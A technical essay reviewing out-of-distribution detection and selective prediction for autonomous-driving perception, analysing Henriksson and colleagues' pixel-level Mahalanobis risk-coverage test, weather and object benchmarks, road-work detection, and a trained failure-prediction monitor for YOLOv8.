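Accepting six predictions instead of eight raises the risk, because the two newly rejected predictions were both correct. *Soft Dice Confidence* (2024), a paper on selective prediction for segmentation, notes that rejecting more lowers the risk "usually (but not necessarily always)". An ideal score would rank the three wrong predictions last, so the risk would reach zero at 70% coverage. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) describe this ideal in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* and add that nobody can expect to have it.

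Geifman and El-Yaniv also showed how to set a threshold in advance. The user chooses a maximum error rate, and an algorithm searches for a threshold on a sample of labelled images. At each candidate threshold, it counts the errors among the accepted images and computes the highest true error rate that is still plausible given that count. For instance, if 1,000 accepted images contain no errors, the true rate is below 0.7% with 99.9% confidence, because a classifier with a higher rate would label all 1,000 correctly less than 0.1% of the time. They tested this on a CIFAR-10 classifier with 93.5% accuracy. The method kept 78.6% of new test images with a limit of 1% and 96.0% with a limit of 5%, and the measured error stayed below the limit in both cases.

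The guarantee requires that new images are independent draws from the same distribution as the sample. A car that drives into a new city, or into snow, breaks this condition.

Reaching very low risk can also require rejecting nearly every input. El-Yaniv and Wiener proved that, for linear classifiers, some data distributions force any system that guarantees zero errors to reject every input, even when a perfect linear rule exists. This is a worst case, and they found much better results for milder distributions, but a safety engineer cannot assume that some threshold will meet any given risk limit.

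One way to set a rejection rule is to assign a penalty to each error and each rejection and minimise the total. Geifman and El-Yaniv doubt that anyone could set meaningful penalties for disengaging an autopilot. The alternative is to fix a limit on risk and keep as much coverage as possible, which *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) calls the bounded-improvement model. Henriksson and colleagues' test takes this form, requiring at most 15% risk with at least 50% of the pixels kept. Both numbers are assumptions, and Henriksson states in his doctoral thesis, *Outlier Detection as a Safety Measure for Safety Critical Deep Learning* (2023), that such requirements are for research purposes only.

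### What a risk of 15% means for pixels

Henriksson and colleagues define risk as 1 minus intersection over union, or IoU, the standard measure of overlap between predicted and true regions. For one class it is

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP+FN}$$

where $TP$ counts the pixels that the network correctly gives this class, $FP$ those that it wrongly gives this class, and $FN$ those of this class that it misses. Suppose a pedestrian covers 100 pixels, and the network labels 90 pixels "person", 80 of them correctly. Then $TP$ is 80, $FP$ is 10 and $FN$ is 20, so the IoU is 80/110, or 73%, and the risk is 27%. The figure for a whole network is the average over the 19 classes.

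A risk of 15% therefore does not mean that 15% of the accepted pixels are wrong. If the pedestrian stood in a frame of 10,000 pixels, the 30 wrong pixels would be an error rate of only 0.3%. The stricter measure is useful because a network that missed every pedestrian could still label more than 99% of pixels correctly. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) also notes that accuracy alone often fails for pixel-level tasks and for classes of very unequal size. However, IoU is a ratio of totals, not an average of separate losses, and neighbouring pixels are not independent, so the guarantee of Geifman and El-Yaniv does not apply to it.

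Henriksson's formula excludes rejected pixels from the calculation by applying the threshold to both the predictions and the labels. If the detector rejects only the 30 wrong pixels in the example, the pedestrian's IoU rises to 100%. If it rejects all 110 pixels, the pedestrian is excluded from the calculation and adds no error to the risk.

### A Mahalanobis score on 19 output values

The three networks are PSPNet and two versions of DeepLab v3+, one based on ResNet-101 and the other on MobileNet-v2, a much smaller network. For each network, Henriksson and colleagues collected up to a million correctly labelled training pixels per class, with no more than 10,000 from any one image. Each pixel has a vector $o$ of 19 softmax values. They computed the mean $\mu_c$ and covariance matrix $S_c$ of these vectors for each class $c$, and scored each new pixel by $d$, its Mahalanobis distance to the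 class the network predicted for it.

The risk-coverage curve then follows from a short procedure:

1. Run the network and give each pixel the class with the highest softmax value.
2. Compute the distance $d$ for each pixel.
3. Accept the pixels whose distance is below a threshold $\epsilon$.
4. Compute the risk, 1 − IoU, on the accepted pixels, and the coverage as the number of accepted pixels divided by the number of labelled ones.
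5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for the next value of $\epsilon$.

This method uses a separate covariance matrix for each class, whereas the original method of Lee and colleagues pools the covariance over all classes. With up to a million pixels and only 19 dimensions, the common classes probably have enough data.

A bigger difference is that Lee and colleagues computed their score from features inside the network, which still carry the information about distance from the training data that softmax discards. The pixel score uses the softmax output, and a covariance matrix cannot recover that information. If flood water produces the same 19 softmax values as dry road, it gets the same score. The score measures how typical an output is of correctly classified pixels in that class, so it is closer to a refined confidence value than to the feature-space Mahalanobis distance.

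Henriksson and colleagues did not report a comparison with plain softmax confidence, which needs no extra computation, so it is unclear whether the Mahalanobis distance adds anything. Plain confidence can do better than more elaborate methods. On ImageNet at 60% coverage, Geifman and El-Yaniv measured an error of 10% with it and more than 20% with Monte Carlo dropout, which runs a network repeatedly with random parts switched off and scores how much its output varies.

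### A covariance matrix with no inverse

The formula for $d$ needs the inverse of $S_c$, but the softmax values of a pixel sum to one, and this leaves the matrix without an inverse in exact arithmetic. With two classes, any rise in one value is an equal fall in the other. If each has variance $v$, the covariance matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix} v & -v \\ -v & v\end{pmatrix}$$

and its determinant is $v^2 - v^2 = 0$. With 19 classes the entries of $o-\mu_c$ always sum to zero, so the data have no variance at all in the direction $(1,1,\dots,1)$, and dividing by that variance is impossible.

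Leaving out one of the 19 values solves the problem. Using a pseudo-inverse, which ignores the direction without variance, also works and normally gives the same distance. Another common fix is to add a small constant to the diagonal of the matrix, but the size of that constant can matter a great deal. For example, the value for "train" probably varies very little among pixels correctly classified as "road", so the inverse gives tiny deviations in that value a very large weight unless the constant limits that weight.

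A plain numerical inversion may also run without an error message, because rounding leaves a tiny variance where the true value is zero. Suppose this variance is $10^{-17}$ and a new pixel's values sum to one only to within $6\times10^{-8}$, which is typical of 32-bit numbers. The rounding error alone adds about 19 to the squared distance, while genuine deviations contribute an average of 18 on the training pixels.

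Henriksson and colleagues write only that they used the "inversed covariance". They released their code but do not name a method or a constant in the paper, and anyone repeating the experiment should settle this first.

### Results on four collections of street images

The Cityscapes validation set has 500 images from cities that are not in the training set. The other test images come from three collections:

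- KITTI-360, with about 61,000 images from Karlsruhe in Germany, split into a training and a validation part;
- A2D2, with about 41,000 images that Audi recorded in south-east Germany;
- BDD100K, from which Henriksson and colleagues used 3,281 images from the United States and 362 from Israel.

None of the three networks had trained on any of these. In each table cell, the first figure is the risk before the detector rejects any pixels, and the second is the share of pixels kept once the risk is down to 15%.

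| Test images | PSPNet | DeepLab, MobileNet | DeepLab, ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes validation | 17.5%; 99.19% | 20.0%; 98.18% | 19.1%; 98.67% |
| KITTI-360 training part | 25.6%; 94.59% | 28.3%; 62.22% | 23.9%; 98.31% |
| KITTI-360 validation part | 27.2%; 86.19% | 29.1%; 46.36% | 25.3%; 93.48% |
| A2D2 | 40.6%; 0.27% | 47.2%; 0.01% | 31.2%; 42.66% |
| BDD100K, United States | 53.1%; 0.08% | 52.4%; 0.06% | 42.6%; 0.61% |
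| BDD100K, Israel | 54.9%; 0.16% | 58.0%; 0.01% | 42.7%; 0.07% |

All three networks pass the test on Cityscapes but fail it on A2D2 and BDD100K. On the American images in BDD100K, PSPNet kept 0.08% of the pixels, an average of about 740 of the 921,600 in each frame.

PSPNet has the lowest starting risk on Cityscapes, but the ResNet version of DeepLab has the lowest on every other set, by nearly ten percentage points on the American images. A team that chose its network by Cityscapes results alone would have picked the wrong one for every other set.

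Henriksson and colleagues call a test set in-distribution if some threshold meets both requirements. By this definition, the KITTI-360 validation images are in-distribution for two of the networks and out-of-distribution for the third. A2D2 is out-of-distribution for the ResNet version of DeepLab, but would have been in-distribution with a risk limit of 15.24% instead of 15%. The label thus shows whether a network performs acceptably on a dataset, which is useful but doesn't establish whether the images are unfamiliar.

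### Did the risk fall drastically?

The paper's abstract states that risk can "drastically be reduced" by giving up coverage, even on unseen datasets. "Drastically" seems fair for KITTI-360 with the best network, the ResNet version of DeepLab, whose risk on the validation images fell from 25.3% to 15% with only 6.5% of the pixels lost. On A2D2, the same network had to give up half of the pixels to halve its risk, to 15.24%. The word seems an overstatement for BDD100K, where giving up half of the pixels reduced the risk by a third, from about 43% to 28.59%, which is still nearly twice the limit.

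The AUC figures, which here appear to measure how well the score separates wrong pixels from right ones, follow the same pattern. They were 0.88 to 0.89 on the Cityscapes validation set, 0.72 to 0.79 on the KITTI-360 validation part, and 0.54 to 0.73 on BDD100K, where the networks made the most errors.

Henriksson's thesis also reports that, for PSPNet on the Cityscapes training set, the risk fell by almost half, from 0.12 to 0.06, when coverage fell by roughly a quarter. The network had been trained on these same images, which also supplied the class means, but even on them no threshold brought the risk down to 0.02.

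The high coverage on Cityscapes could also hide heavy rejection in rare classes, because coverage counts every pixel equally, while an IoU averaged over classes counts every class equally. If a rare class takes up 0.1% of all pixels and has an IoU of 40%, rejecting all of its wrong pixels would raise the average over 19 classes by about 3 points and reduce coverage by at most 0.15%. PSPNet needed a gain of only 2.5 points on the Cityscapes validation set, so in principle one rare class could have supplied it. The published figures don't show which classes the rejected pixels came from, and the rare classes in street scenes include riders and motorcycles.

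### Thresholds chosen image by image

Henriksson and colleagues tried 60 thresholds for each image, spaced from the smallest distance in that image to the largest, rather than applying one threshold to a whole dataset. They then averaged risk and coverage over all images at each of the 60 positions. They call this method infeasible for online use.

The procedure also defeats much of the purpose of an OOD detector. Suppose the pixels of a clear image have distances from 1 to 10 and those of a snowy image have distances from 20 to 40. A threshold halfway along each image's range is 5.5 for the clear image and 30 for the snowy one. It rejects clear-image pixels with distances above 5.5 but accepts snowy-image pixels with distances up to 30, three times the clear image's maximum. A fixed threshold of 10 would accept the whole clear image and reject the whole snowy one. A single extreme pixel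 can also stretch the scale for its entire image.

Henriksson and colleagues say that treating each image individually shows the method's optimal performance. This doesn't quite follow, because the same relative position may not be best for every image, and a fixed threshold can reject a bad image altogether. The curves could therefore be too favourable or too harsh.

They also read the coverage at 15% risk from curves computed with the correct labels of the test images. A car has no such labels, so its makers would have to set a distance threshold on, for example, Cityscapes and accept whatever risk results in Karlsruhe or California. The paper doesn't measure the risk that results from a threshold set this way, though that experiment would be the most useful one for a safety engineer.

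### When a stricter threshold made things worse

On several test sets, PSPNet's risk rose as the threshold got stricter. Henriksson and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, which makes the network overconfident and causes the detector to remove correctly classified pixels instead of misclassified ones. They suggest that a safety requirement could rule out such increases.

The Mahalanobis distance may be part of the cause, since it penalises deviations from the mean in either direction. If correct road pixels average 95% for "road", a pixel with 95% lies at the centre of the class and one with 99.9% lies further out. A very strict threshold would then keep pixels near the average confidence and reject the most confident ones, which a threshold on softmax confidence cannot do. Small pixel counts probably contribute too, because a few errors can change a class's IoU a lot when few of its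 pixels remain. Both explanations are conjectures, but they would be easy to test.

An engineer cannot assume that rejecting more pixels makes the system safer. They have to measure the effect across the full range of detector thresholds, for each network and each kind of road.

### Different cameras and different labels

Geography may matter less than other differences between the datasets. Henriksson and colleagues sorted the images by location, but the results on A2D2 were poor even though it comes from Germany, like most of the training data.

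KITTI-360 images have a width-to-height ratio of 3.74 to 1, compared with 2 to 1 for Cityscapes, but the dataset's labelling rules build on the Cityscapes rules. BDD100K uses the same 19 classes as Cityscapes, though not all of its cameras face straight ahead. A2D2 divides some broad classes into finer ones, such as "drivable cobblestone" alongside "normal street", and Henriksson and colleagues did not merge these for the test.

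Differences in labelling between the training and test sets are a problem for any detector. If the network labels cobbles as road, as it was trained to, and the test set expects another class, the evaluation counts an error that would not affect the driving. The detector has no basis for rejecting the pixel, since it may look just like the road in the training images. Such cases raise the measured risk and lower the AUC even though perception has not failed.

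Henriksson concludes in his thesis that consistent labels mattered more than where the images came from, and he likens the exercise to "comparing apples to oranges". This is plausible, but neither the paper nor the thesis tests these two factors separately, for instance by relabelling some of the A2D2 images. Henriksson and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and propose retraining the networks on a mix of datasets. Until someone does so, the poor results on BDD100K and A2D2 are evidence that these networks do not transfer well, but weaker evidence of how often a pixel detector misses real hazards.

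### Criticism of the area under the curve

Researchers often summarise a risk-coverage curve by the area under it (AURC), where lower is better. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) argues that AURC gives too much weight to errors made with high confidence. With 20 predictions ranked by confidence, moving an error from first to second lowers the area by 0.05, while moving one from tenth to eleventh lowers it by only 0.005.

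The cause is the denominator. Risk divides the accepted errors by the number of accepted predictions, which is very small at the left end of the curve. Traub and colleagues propose a generalized risk that divides by the number of all predictions, accepted or not:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell(f(x_i),y_i)\,g(x_i)$$

In the earlier example with ten predictions, the ordinary risk rose from 12.5% to 16.7% when the system accepted six predictions instead of eight. The generalized risk stayed at 10%, because one of the ten predictions was still an undetected error. Generalized risk can never rise as the threshold gets stricter. But a system that rejects everything has a generalized risk of zero, so one still has to report coverage with it.

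In experiments with 13 confidence scores on six datasets, changing the measure changed which three scores performed best on five of the datasets. In one case on CIFAR-10, the old measure rated one system higher despite its lower accuracy and worse ranking, mainly because the other system had made a few very confident errors. The images behind those errors were ambiguous or mislabelled. Street datasets with conflicting labelling rules could well produce the same effect.

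Traub and colleagues' criticism applies to comparisons over the whole curve. They accept ordinary risk at a single fixed threshold, so the criticism does not undermine the design of the 15% test.

### Pixel coverage and operational coverage

An average pixel coverage of 95% is almost no guide to how much of the time the vehicle could keep driving, because the rejected pixels can include whole pedestrians. A pedestrian who fills a box 40 pixels wide and 130 high takes up 5,200 of the 2,097,152 pixels in a Cityscapes image, or 0.25%. At 95% coverage, the detector could reject 20 such pedestrians in a single frame, and at PSPNet's 99.19% on the validation set, it could still reject three.

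Three hypothetical frames show that coverage can even point the wrong way:

| What the detector rejects | Pixel coverage | Can the vehicle drive on? |
|---|---|---|
| Sky and the upper floors of buildings | 60% | Yes |
| Thin outlines around parked cars and trees | 95% | Probably |
| One pedestrian at the kerb | 99.75% | Not at normal speed |

All three frames meet the study's requirement of at least 50% coverage. In the last one, the network may have labelled the pedestrian correctly, and if so, rejecting those pixels removes correct information about the most important object in the scene. The risk would hardly change, because its calculation excludes rejected pixels.

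The effect of rejection on the vehicle depends on how the planner treats pixels without a label. If it treats them as free space, the car may drive into the pedestrian. If it treats them as obstacles, the car will stop for the pedestrian, but it may also brake for a strip of uncertain pixels along a shadow. Henriksson and colleagues argue that rejecting a prediction does not remove the danger, and that the vehicle should respond by proceeding with caution. They did not include a planner in their experiments, so they could not measure how much such caution would slow the car or how often the car would stop.

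Averages also don't show how rejections are spread over time. A detector that rejects 5% of the pixels in every frame, all of them in the sky, has the same coverage as one that rejects every pixel in one frame out of twenty. A vehicle using the first detector could drive without interruption, while one using the second would repeatedly lose sight of the road for an instant. Henriksson left time series out of his thesis for lack of suitable public data, though he names A2D2 and KITTI-360 as datasets that would allow such tests.

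He sketches a requirement more relevant to driving. In 99% of sequences of ten consecutive frames, recorded at ten frames a second, the IoU may fall below 80% in at most two frames. He could not test this because the labelled frames in Cityscapes are too far apart in time. Another of his examples limits the overlap requirement to objects within 80 metres. A requirement that combined the two, and applied to each pedestrian or vehicle near the planned path instead of to all pixels, would be a much better indicator of whether the car can continue. Translating it into operational coverage would still require a planner.

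## Bad weather, unknown objects and road works: how detectors compare

Henriksson and colleagues tested only one score, so their results don't show whether another kind of detector would handle unfamiliar streets better. A comparison presented in April 2026 covered nine detectors from four families, using both simulated and real driving images. Distance-based detectors measure how far an image lies from the training data, and density-based ones fit a probability distribution to those data. Reconstruction-based detectors rebuild the image and measure the error. The fourth family uses generative adversarial networks, in which one network generates images and another learns to distinguish them from real ones. An automatic process produced the unfamiliar images by applying three weather effects and four kinds of adversarial change. Distance-based detectors did best overall, followed closely by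 density-based ones. The other two families gave less consistent results.

### Weather and foreign streets

Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, compared three ways of scoring a whole street image. They used U3HS, a segmentation network that also estimates its uncertainty at each pixel, and trained it on Cityscapes. For two of the scores, they averaged the network's inner features over the whole image into a single vector. The nearest-neighbour score uses the distance from this vector to that of the 50th closest training image. The density score measures how improbable the vector is under a mixture of Gaussians fitted to the training images. The third score is the average of the pixel uncertainties.

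The table gives FPR95, with Cityscapes as the familiar set.

| Test images | Density | Nearest neighbour | Average uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian streets (IDD) | 0.79% | 0.85% | 99.67% |
| German streets (A2D2) | 0.59% | 0.85% | 97.51% |
| Fog, rain, snow and night (ACDC) | 0.33% | 0.20% | 97.90% |
| Cityscapes with synthetic rain | 4.53% | 5.38% | 97.11% |
| Cityscapes with synthetic fog | 64.11% | 62.01% | 95.08% |

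Random guessing would accept 95%, so average uncertainty did no better than chance. On the Indian streets its AUC was 0.10, which means the familiar Cityscapes image got a higher uncertainty than the Indian one in about 90% of pairs. Reversing the sign would not be a safe fix. With another network, Prior2Former, the same kind of score had an AUC of 0.70 on the Indian streets and 0.19 on A2D2, so the correct sign depends on the dataset. Schmidt and colleagues point out that both networks estimate uncertainty in a way suited to small unknown objects, and that averaging can hide a change that affects the whole image.

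The other two scores' near-perfect results on the first three rows are weak evidence that they recognise dangerous weather. A2D2 shows ordinary driving in Germany, and Schmidt and colleagues count it as a minor shift, yet the detectors flagged it about as reliably as the fog, snow and night scenes in ACDC. The simplest explanation is that they react to the camera or to some other difference between datasets. It also fits the results on the two synthetic-weather sets, which were made from Cityscapes images and were the hardest to detect. If this explanation is right, a detector could reject nearly every frame on a sunny day after a manufacturer changed its camera supplier.

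A score can also be built to ignore most of what differs between countries. *Image Quality Dependent Degradation for AI Systems* (2026) describes one that uses only measures of image quality, with a density model fitted to American images from BDD100K. The paper reports a wider range of scores for real European images than for new American ones, but many of the European images were similar in quality to the training images. Such a score should raise fewer alarms when a car crosses a border, but it would presumably also accept a sharp, well-lit picture of an overturned truck.

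### How synthetic fog works, and what it leaves out

Synthetic fog is useful because the street, the camera and the correct labels all stay the same. The usual method blends each pixel's original colour $J$ with the colour of the fog $A$, according to the distance $d$ to the object:

$$I = J\,e^{-\beta d} + A\,(1-e^{-\beta d})$$

The constant $\beta$ sets the density of the fog. At $\beta = 0.02$ per metre, an object 50 metres away keeps 37% of its original colour, and the fog's colour makes up the rest.

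Schmidt and colleagues scored three densities with the Gaussian mixture. They also used mean intersection over union (IoU) to measure how well the two networks still segmented the street.

| $\beta$ | Colour kept at 50 m | FPR95 | AUC | Overlap, Prior2Former | Overlap, U3HS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 78% | 84.3% | 0.68 | 75.8% | 58.8% |
| 0.01 | 61% | 44.8% | 0.87 | 73.6% | 56.2% |
| 0.02 | 37% | 7.0% | 0.99 | 68.5% | 51.9% |

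The detector misses most of the light fog and catches most of the dense fog, which also hurts segmentation most. The paper concludes that the missed fog matters less, and reports a strong correlation between detection and segmentation quality. But the correlation rests on only three points, and without a fog-free row in the comparison, readers can't tell how much the lightest fog degrades segmentation.

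Whether light fog is harmless depends on the network and the task. In another experiment, the researchers added the same fog to Lost and Found, a collection of street images with small obstacles on the road, and tested how well the networks picked out the obstacles. For U3HS, the share of ordinary pixels wrongly flagged rose from 26.1% without fog to 45.4% in the lightest fog, while Prior2Former was hardly affected. The whole-image detector accepted 92.3% of the images with the lightest fog as normal.

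Adding synthetic weather to a dry scene leaves many effects of real weather untested. The formula above lowers contrast with distance, but it doesn't put drops on the lens, make the road reflect headlights or change how people walk and drive. Snow is even harder to simulate because it covers lane markings and changes the outlines of parked cars. Good results on synthetic weather show only that a detector can detect a particular image filter. Real bad-weather images avoid this problem but usually come from a different camera and different streets, as ACDC's do here. The cleanest test would film the same route with the same camera in dry and wet conditions.

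Whole-image scores also detect small changes poorly. Schmidt and colleagues pasted white boxes into images to imitate a sensor fault, and could not reliably detect boxes smaller than 0.7% of the image. The 40-by-130-pixel pedestrian in the earlier Cityscapes example covers 0.25%. To detect an unknown object of that size on the road, a detector has to score parts of the image separately.

### Single objects: deer, carriages and beer bikes

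Nitsch, Itkina and colleagues (2020) ran an early test of this kind in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Automotive Perception*. Their motivating example is a deer, which a classifier trained only on road users may confidently label as a car. They cropped single objects from the driving datasets KITTI and nuScenes and trained a classifier on each dataset. They used ImageNet test images as the unfamiliar objects.

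They trained the classifier together with a second network that generates artificial unfamiliar images, so that the classifier learned to assign those images low confidence. After training, they fitted a Gaussian to the raw class scores of each class and compared several ways of scoring a new object, including the Mahalanobis distance, converted to a probability, and cosine similarity, which measures only the angle between the object's vector and the class average.

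The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when a detector finds most of the target objects with few mistakes. In each cell, the first figure is for familiar objects as the target and the second is for unfamiliar ones.

| Score | KITTI | nuScenes |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 79.0%; 94.7% | 75.0%; 90.6% |
| Mahalanobis | 76.4%; 60.7% | 67.0%; 63.7% |
| Cosine similarity | 89.9%; 90.3% | 91.5%; 87.9% |

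The Mahalanobis score did worse than plain softmax confidence on all four figures. Nitsch and colleagues suspect that better estimates of the covariance would help. The score also had limited information to use, because each vector held only four or ten class scores, while Lee and colleagues used hundreds of inner features. Cosine similarity ignores the length of the vector, as does Müller and Hein's later repair of the Mahalanobis score. The resemblance is suggestive, but the two experiments used different layers of the network.

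Their other measure, detection accuracy at the best possible threshold, is harder to interpret. Three methods scored exactly 84.61% on KITTI, which may be because they gave every object the same answer. Choosing the best threshold also requires the scores of the unfamiliar test objects, the same problem as in Lee and colleagues' tuning.

The test was flawed because some of the ImageNet photographs contain cars, and it was probably easy because most of the rest look nothing like a crop from a street scene. A few hand-picked examples are closer to the real problem. The softmax score accepted a horse-drawn carriage from Vienna as a car, while cosine similarity rejected it. Both rejected a "beer bike", a pedal-powered bar that carries groups through some German cities.

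### Obstacles on the road: pixels and boxes

Images from a moving car are not already cropped to individual objects, so the network has to find an unknown object before scoring it. Segmentation networks have an advantage because they give every pixel a score. *Fishyscapes* (2019) introduced the first public benchmark for detecting unknown objects in street segmentation, and its results showed that the problem was far from solved, even in ordinary situations. Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk, in *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, review progress on two widely used successors, the obstacle track of SegmentMeIfYouCan and a version of Lost and Found.

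FPR95 usually has the opposite meaning on these benchmarks. It is the share of ordinary pixels wrongly flagged when the threshold is set to catch 95% of obstacle pixels. On fog-free Lost and Found images, Schmidt and colleagues measured 16.8% for Prior2Former and 26.1% for U3HS. Even at the lower rate, a car would keep braking for empty road if the wrongly flagged pixels lay in its planned path.

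Object detectors have a different weakness. They draw boxes only around what they classify as objects, and their training treats everything unlabelled as background. A network trained on images containing unlabelled deer has in effect learned to ignore deer. Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues point out in *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (2026) that most OOD methods for object detectors score only the boxes the detector has already drawn. An object without a box gets no score, however unfamiliar it looks, and the planner receives no sign that anything is there.

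They address this by training the detector directly on unknown objects. They asked a chatbot for things that would be unusual in a street and used an image generator to paint them into ordinary street scenes. Because the generator sometimes drew nothing or redrew the car it was meant to replace, they checked each result with a second detector that can search for objects by name. They then added an "unknown" class and fine-tuned the original detector on about 10,700 of these images.

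The table shows the share of unknown objects found and the number of false boxes. VOS is an earlier method that generates artificial outliers among the features of known objects. The first row is a detector trained only on known classes, and any box it draws around an unknown object counts as a find.

| Detector | RoadObstacle | RoadAnomaly | Lost and Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known classes only | 25.5%; 144 | 60.9%; 6,772 | 28.7%; 3,932 |
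| VOS | 2.9%; 17 | 39.8%; 2,359 | 17.3%; 921 |
| Trained on painted objects | 85.2%; 471 | 57.3%; 1,222 | 64.6%; 2,565 |

VOS found 16 of the 557 obstacles in RoadObstacle, fewer than the detector with no OOD training, which suggests that the missing boxes are the main problem there. The new method found 474 but drew almost as many false boxes, and on Lost and Found about two-thirds of its boxes were false. Average precision on known objects fell only slightly, from 42.2% to 40.6%.

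The result depends on how closely the painted objects resemble the real ones. RoadObstacle shows isolated objects on a road seen from a car, much like the training images. RoadAnomaly has photographs from the web, some with flocks of sheep. There the method found slightly fewer objects than the untrained detector, but with far fewer false boxes. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of training works less well when the test objects do not resemble the training ones. This limitation matters because designers worry most about objects that nobody thought to paint.

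The benchmarks are also flawed. *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection* (2026) finds that up to 13% of the objects in widely used test sets conflict with the tests' intended design. Differences of a few points between methods may therefore mean little, but a flaw of that size could not explain the gap between 2.9% and 85.2%.

Unknown objects are also much more common in benchmarks than on roads. *AD4AD* (2026) uses AnoVox, a set of simulated scenes in which about 14.8% of the camera frames contain an anomaly. A detector that catches 90% of these frames and raises a false alarm on 5% of the others would raise about 133 correct alarms and 43 false ones in 1,000 AnoVox frames, so about three in four alarms would be correct. On a road where one frame in 1,000 contains an anomaly, the same detector would raise about 55 false alarms for every correct one.

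Lidar research is at an earlier stage. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) describes the work on driving as relatively limited and without a dedicated benchmark, so researchers adapt general datasets such as KITTI and nuScenes or use the CARLA driving simulator. Lidars also differ in how they arrange their beams and measure reflected light, so taking unfamiliar objects from another dataset changes the sensor as well as the object, the same problem as with A2D2's cameras. *OpenAD* offers 2,000 scenarios with uncommon objects, drawn from five driving datasets, for testing 3D detection. It may help, but a detector can find uncommon objects without necessarily recognizing them as uncommon. The camera error rates above may not carry over to lidar.

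### Road works made of familiar parts

Much of what road works contain is ordinary, unlike a deer or a flock of sheep. Ghosh, Tamburo and colleagues (2024), in *ROADWork Dataset*, collected 7,416 images of work zones from 18 American cities. They labelled 15 kinds of object, including cones, barriers, workers and arrow boards, and recorded 360 different sign texts. Nearly all the images show daytime scenes in good weather.

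Some work-zone objects were unfamiliar to existing systems. Ghosh and colleagues tested two detectors that can search for any named object, which reached average precisions of only 2.9% and 4.2%. A standard detector trained on the new images reached 29.9%. The objects' appearance also varies between cities, and detectors trained in one city did clearly worse on barricades and vertical panels in others. A work zone full of such objects might well get a high OOD score.

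In Nitsch and colleagues' nuScenes test, cones, barriers and construction vehicles were among the ten classes the classifier had trained on, so any sensible score should rate them as familiar. A detector that examines each object separately does not register when cones run across the lane instead of beside it.

Scoring the whole image doesn't necessarily help. To compute their scores, Schmidt and colleagues first average the features over the height and width of the image, which preserves how much of something is present but discards where it is. If a cone produced the same features wherever it stood, moving twenty cones from the kerb to the middle of the road would leave the average unchanged. Real networks are somewhat sensitive to position and context, so the average would change a little, but perhaps no more than it does between two ordinary streets. Schmidt and colleagues make the related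 point that known objects in unusual places behave like unknown objects if the network depends on location, and aren't a special case if it doesn't.

This account of road works is inferred from how the scores work, not measured. Ghosh and colleagues test object detection, sign reading, scene description and drivable-path prediction, but not OOD scores. A direct test would be fairly easy to run by comparing the scores of the same cones and lorries on the same street, once at the side and once closing the lane.

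Even a working OOD detector would give the planner little information about how to act. In one of Ghosh and colleagues' sequences, a worker holds up a sign that reads "STOP" and then turns it to "SLOW" as a truck passes. The worker, road and sign stay the same, and only the word on the sign indicates whether the car may proceed. An OOD score that was high for both frames would keep the car waiting at "SLOW", while one that was low for both would let it drive on at "STOP".

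For these reasons, it may be better to treat road works as a known hazard and train a network to find them, as *Deep Neural Network Based Roadwork Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2026) does. Ghosh and colleagues counted an image as a work zone if it contained at least three work-zone objects of at least two kinds, covering at least 10% of the picture. With their trained detector, this rule found 411 work-zone images in BDD100K, and 84.9% of its finds were correct. With one of the general-purpose detectors, it found only 32.

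The rule needs no OOD score, but it cannot distinguish an active closure from idle equipment by the road, and it would miss a ramp closed by two cones. Waymo's later work-zone recall suggests the problem extends well beyond public datasets.

### Harmless snow, missed pedestrians

The deeper objection to OOD detection is that a network can handle unfamiliar inputs correctly and make mistakes on familiar ones. A detector may stop the car for light snow that doesn't impair the network's perception, yet raise no alarm on a clear, ordinary street where the network has missed a pedestrian behind a parked van. Ferreira and colleagues and Hodge and colleagues both raised this as a matter of definition, and there is now a direct test of how much it matters.

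Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, asked a narrower question than whether an image is unfamiliar. They trained a monitor to predict whether an object detector, YOLOv8, had missed anyone in the picture. It works in four steps:

1. YOLOv8 processes the image, and so does DINO, a general-purpose vision network that has learned from a large number of unlabelled images.
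2. Two small trained networks turn the inner features of YOLOv8 and the output of DINO into vectors of 64 numbers each.
3. The monitor measures the angle between the two vectors. Training on labelled photographs has made the angle small where YOLOv8 found everyone and large where it missed someone.
4. If the angle is too large, the monitor rejects the image.

Two unrelated vectors with 64 entries are nearly always close to perpendicular, so an input that either network handles poorly should trigger an alarm by default.

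The monitor's threshold was set to reject 5% of the images in which YOLOv8 had found every person. The table gives the share of people that YOLOv8 found in the images each monitor accepted. YOLOv8 had trained on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. The last two columns come from a companion set of unusual images.

| Monitor | Familiar (COCO) | Rain, snow and fog | Average of six unusual kinds |
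|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3% | 66.1% | 29.1% |
| Nearest neighbour | 65.1% | 68.3% | 32.8% |
| ViM, another OOD score | 65.5% | 67.3% | 32.4% |
| Trained failure predictor | 84.5% | 71.4% | 34.2% |

On familiar photographs, the OOD scores did little better than chance at telling safe images from unsafe ones, with an AUC of 0.53 to 0.54, against 0.93 for the trained monitor. Zimmermann and colleagues did not test the Mahalanobis score, but it measures the same kind of thing as the nearest-neighbour distance and would probably have done no better. The detector misses people in ordinary pictures because they are small or partly hidden, which does not make the images unfamiliar.

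The gain is large, but the tables do not include coverage, so nobody can tell how often a car with this monitor would slow down. The test set contains 10,777 people, of whom YOLOv8 found 64.3%. For the share to reach 84.5% among accepted images, at least two-thirds of the people it missed must be in images that the monitor rejected. Those rejections must have lowered coverage, and as with rejected pixels, the people in the rejected images are still there.

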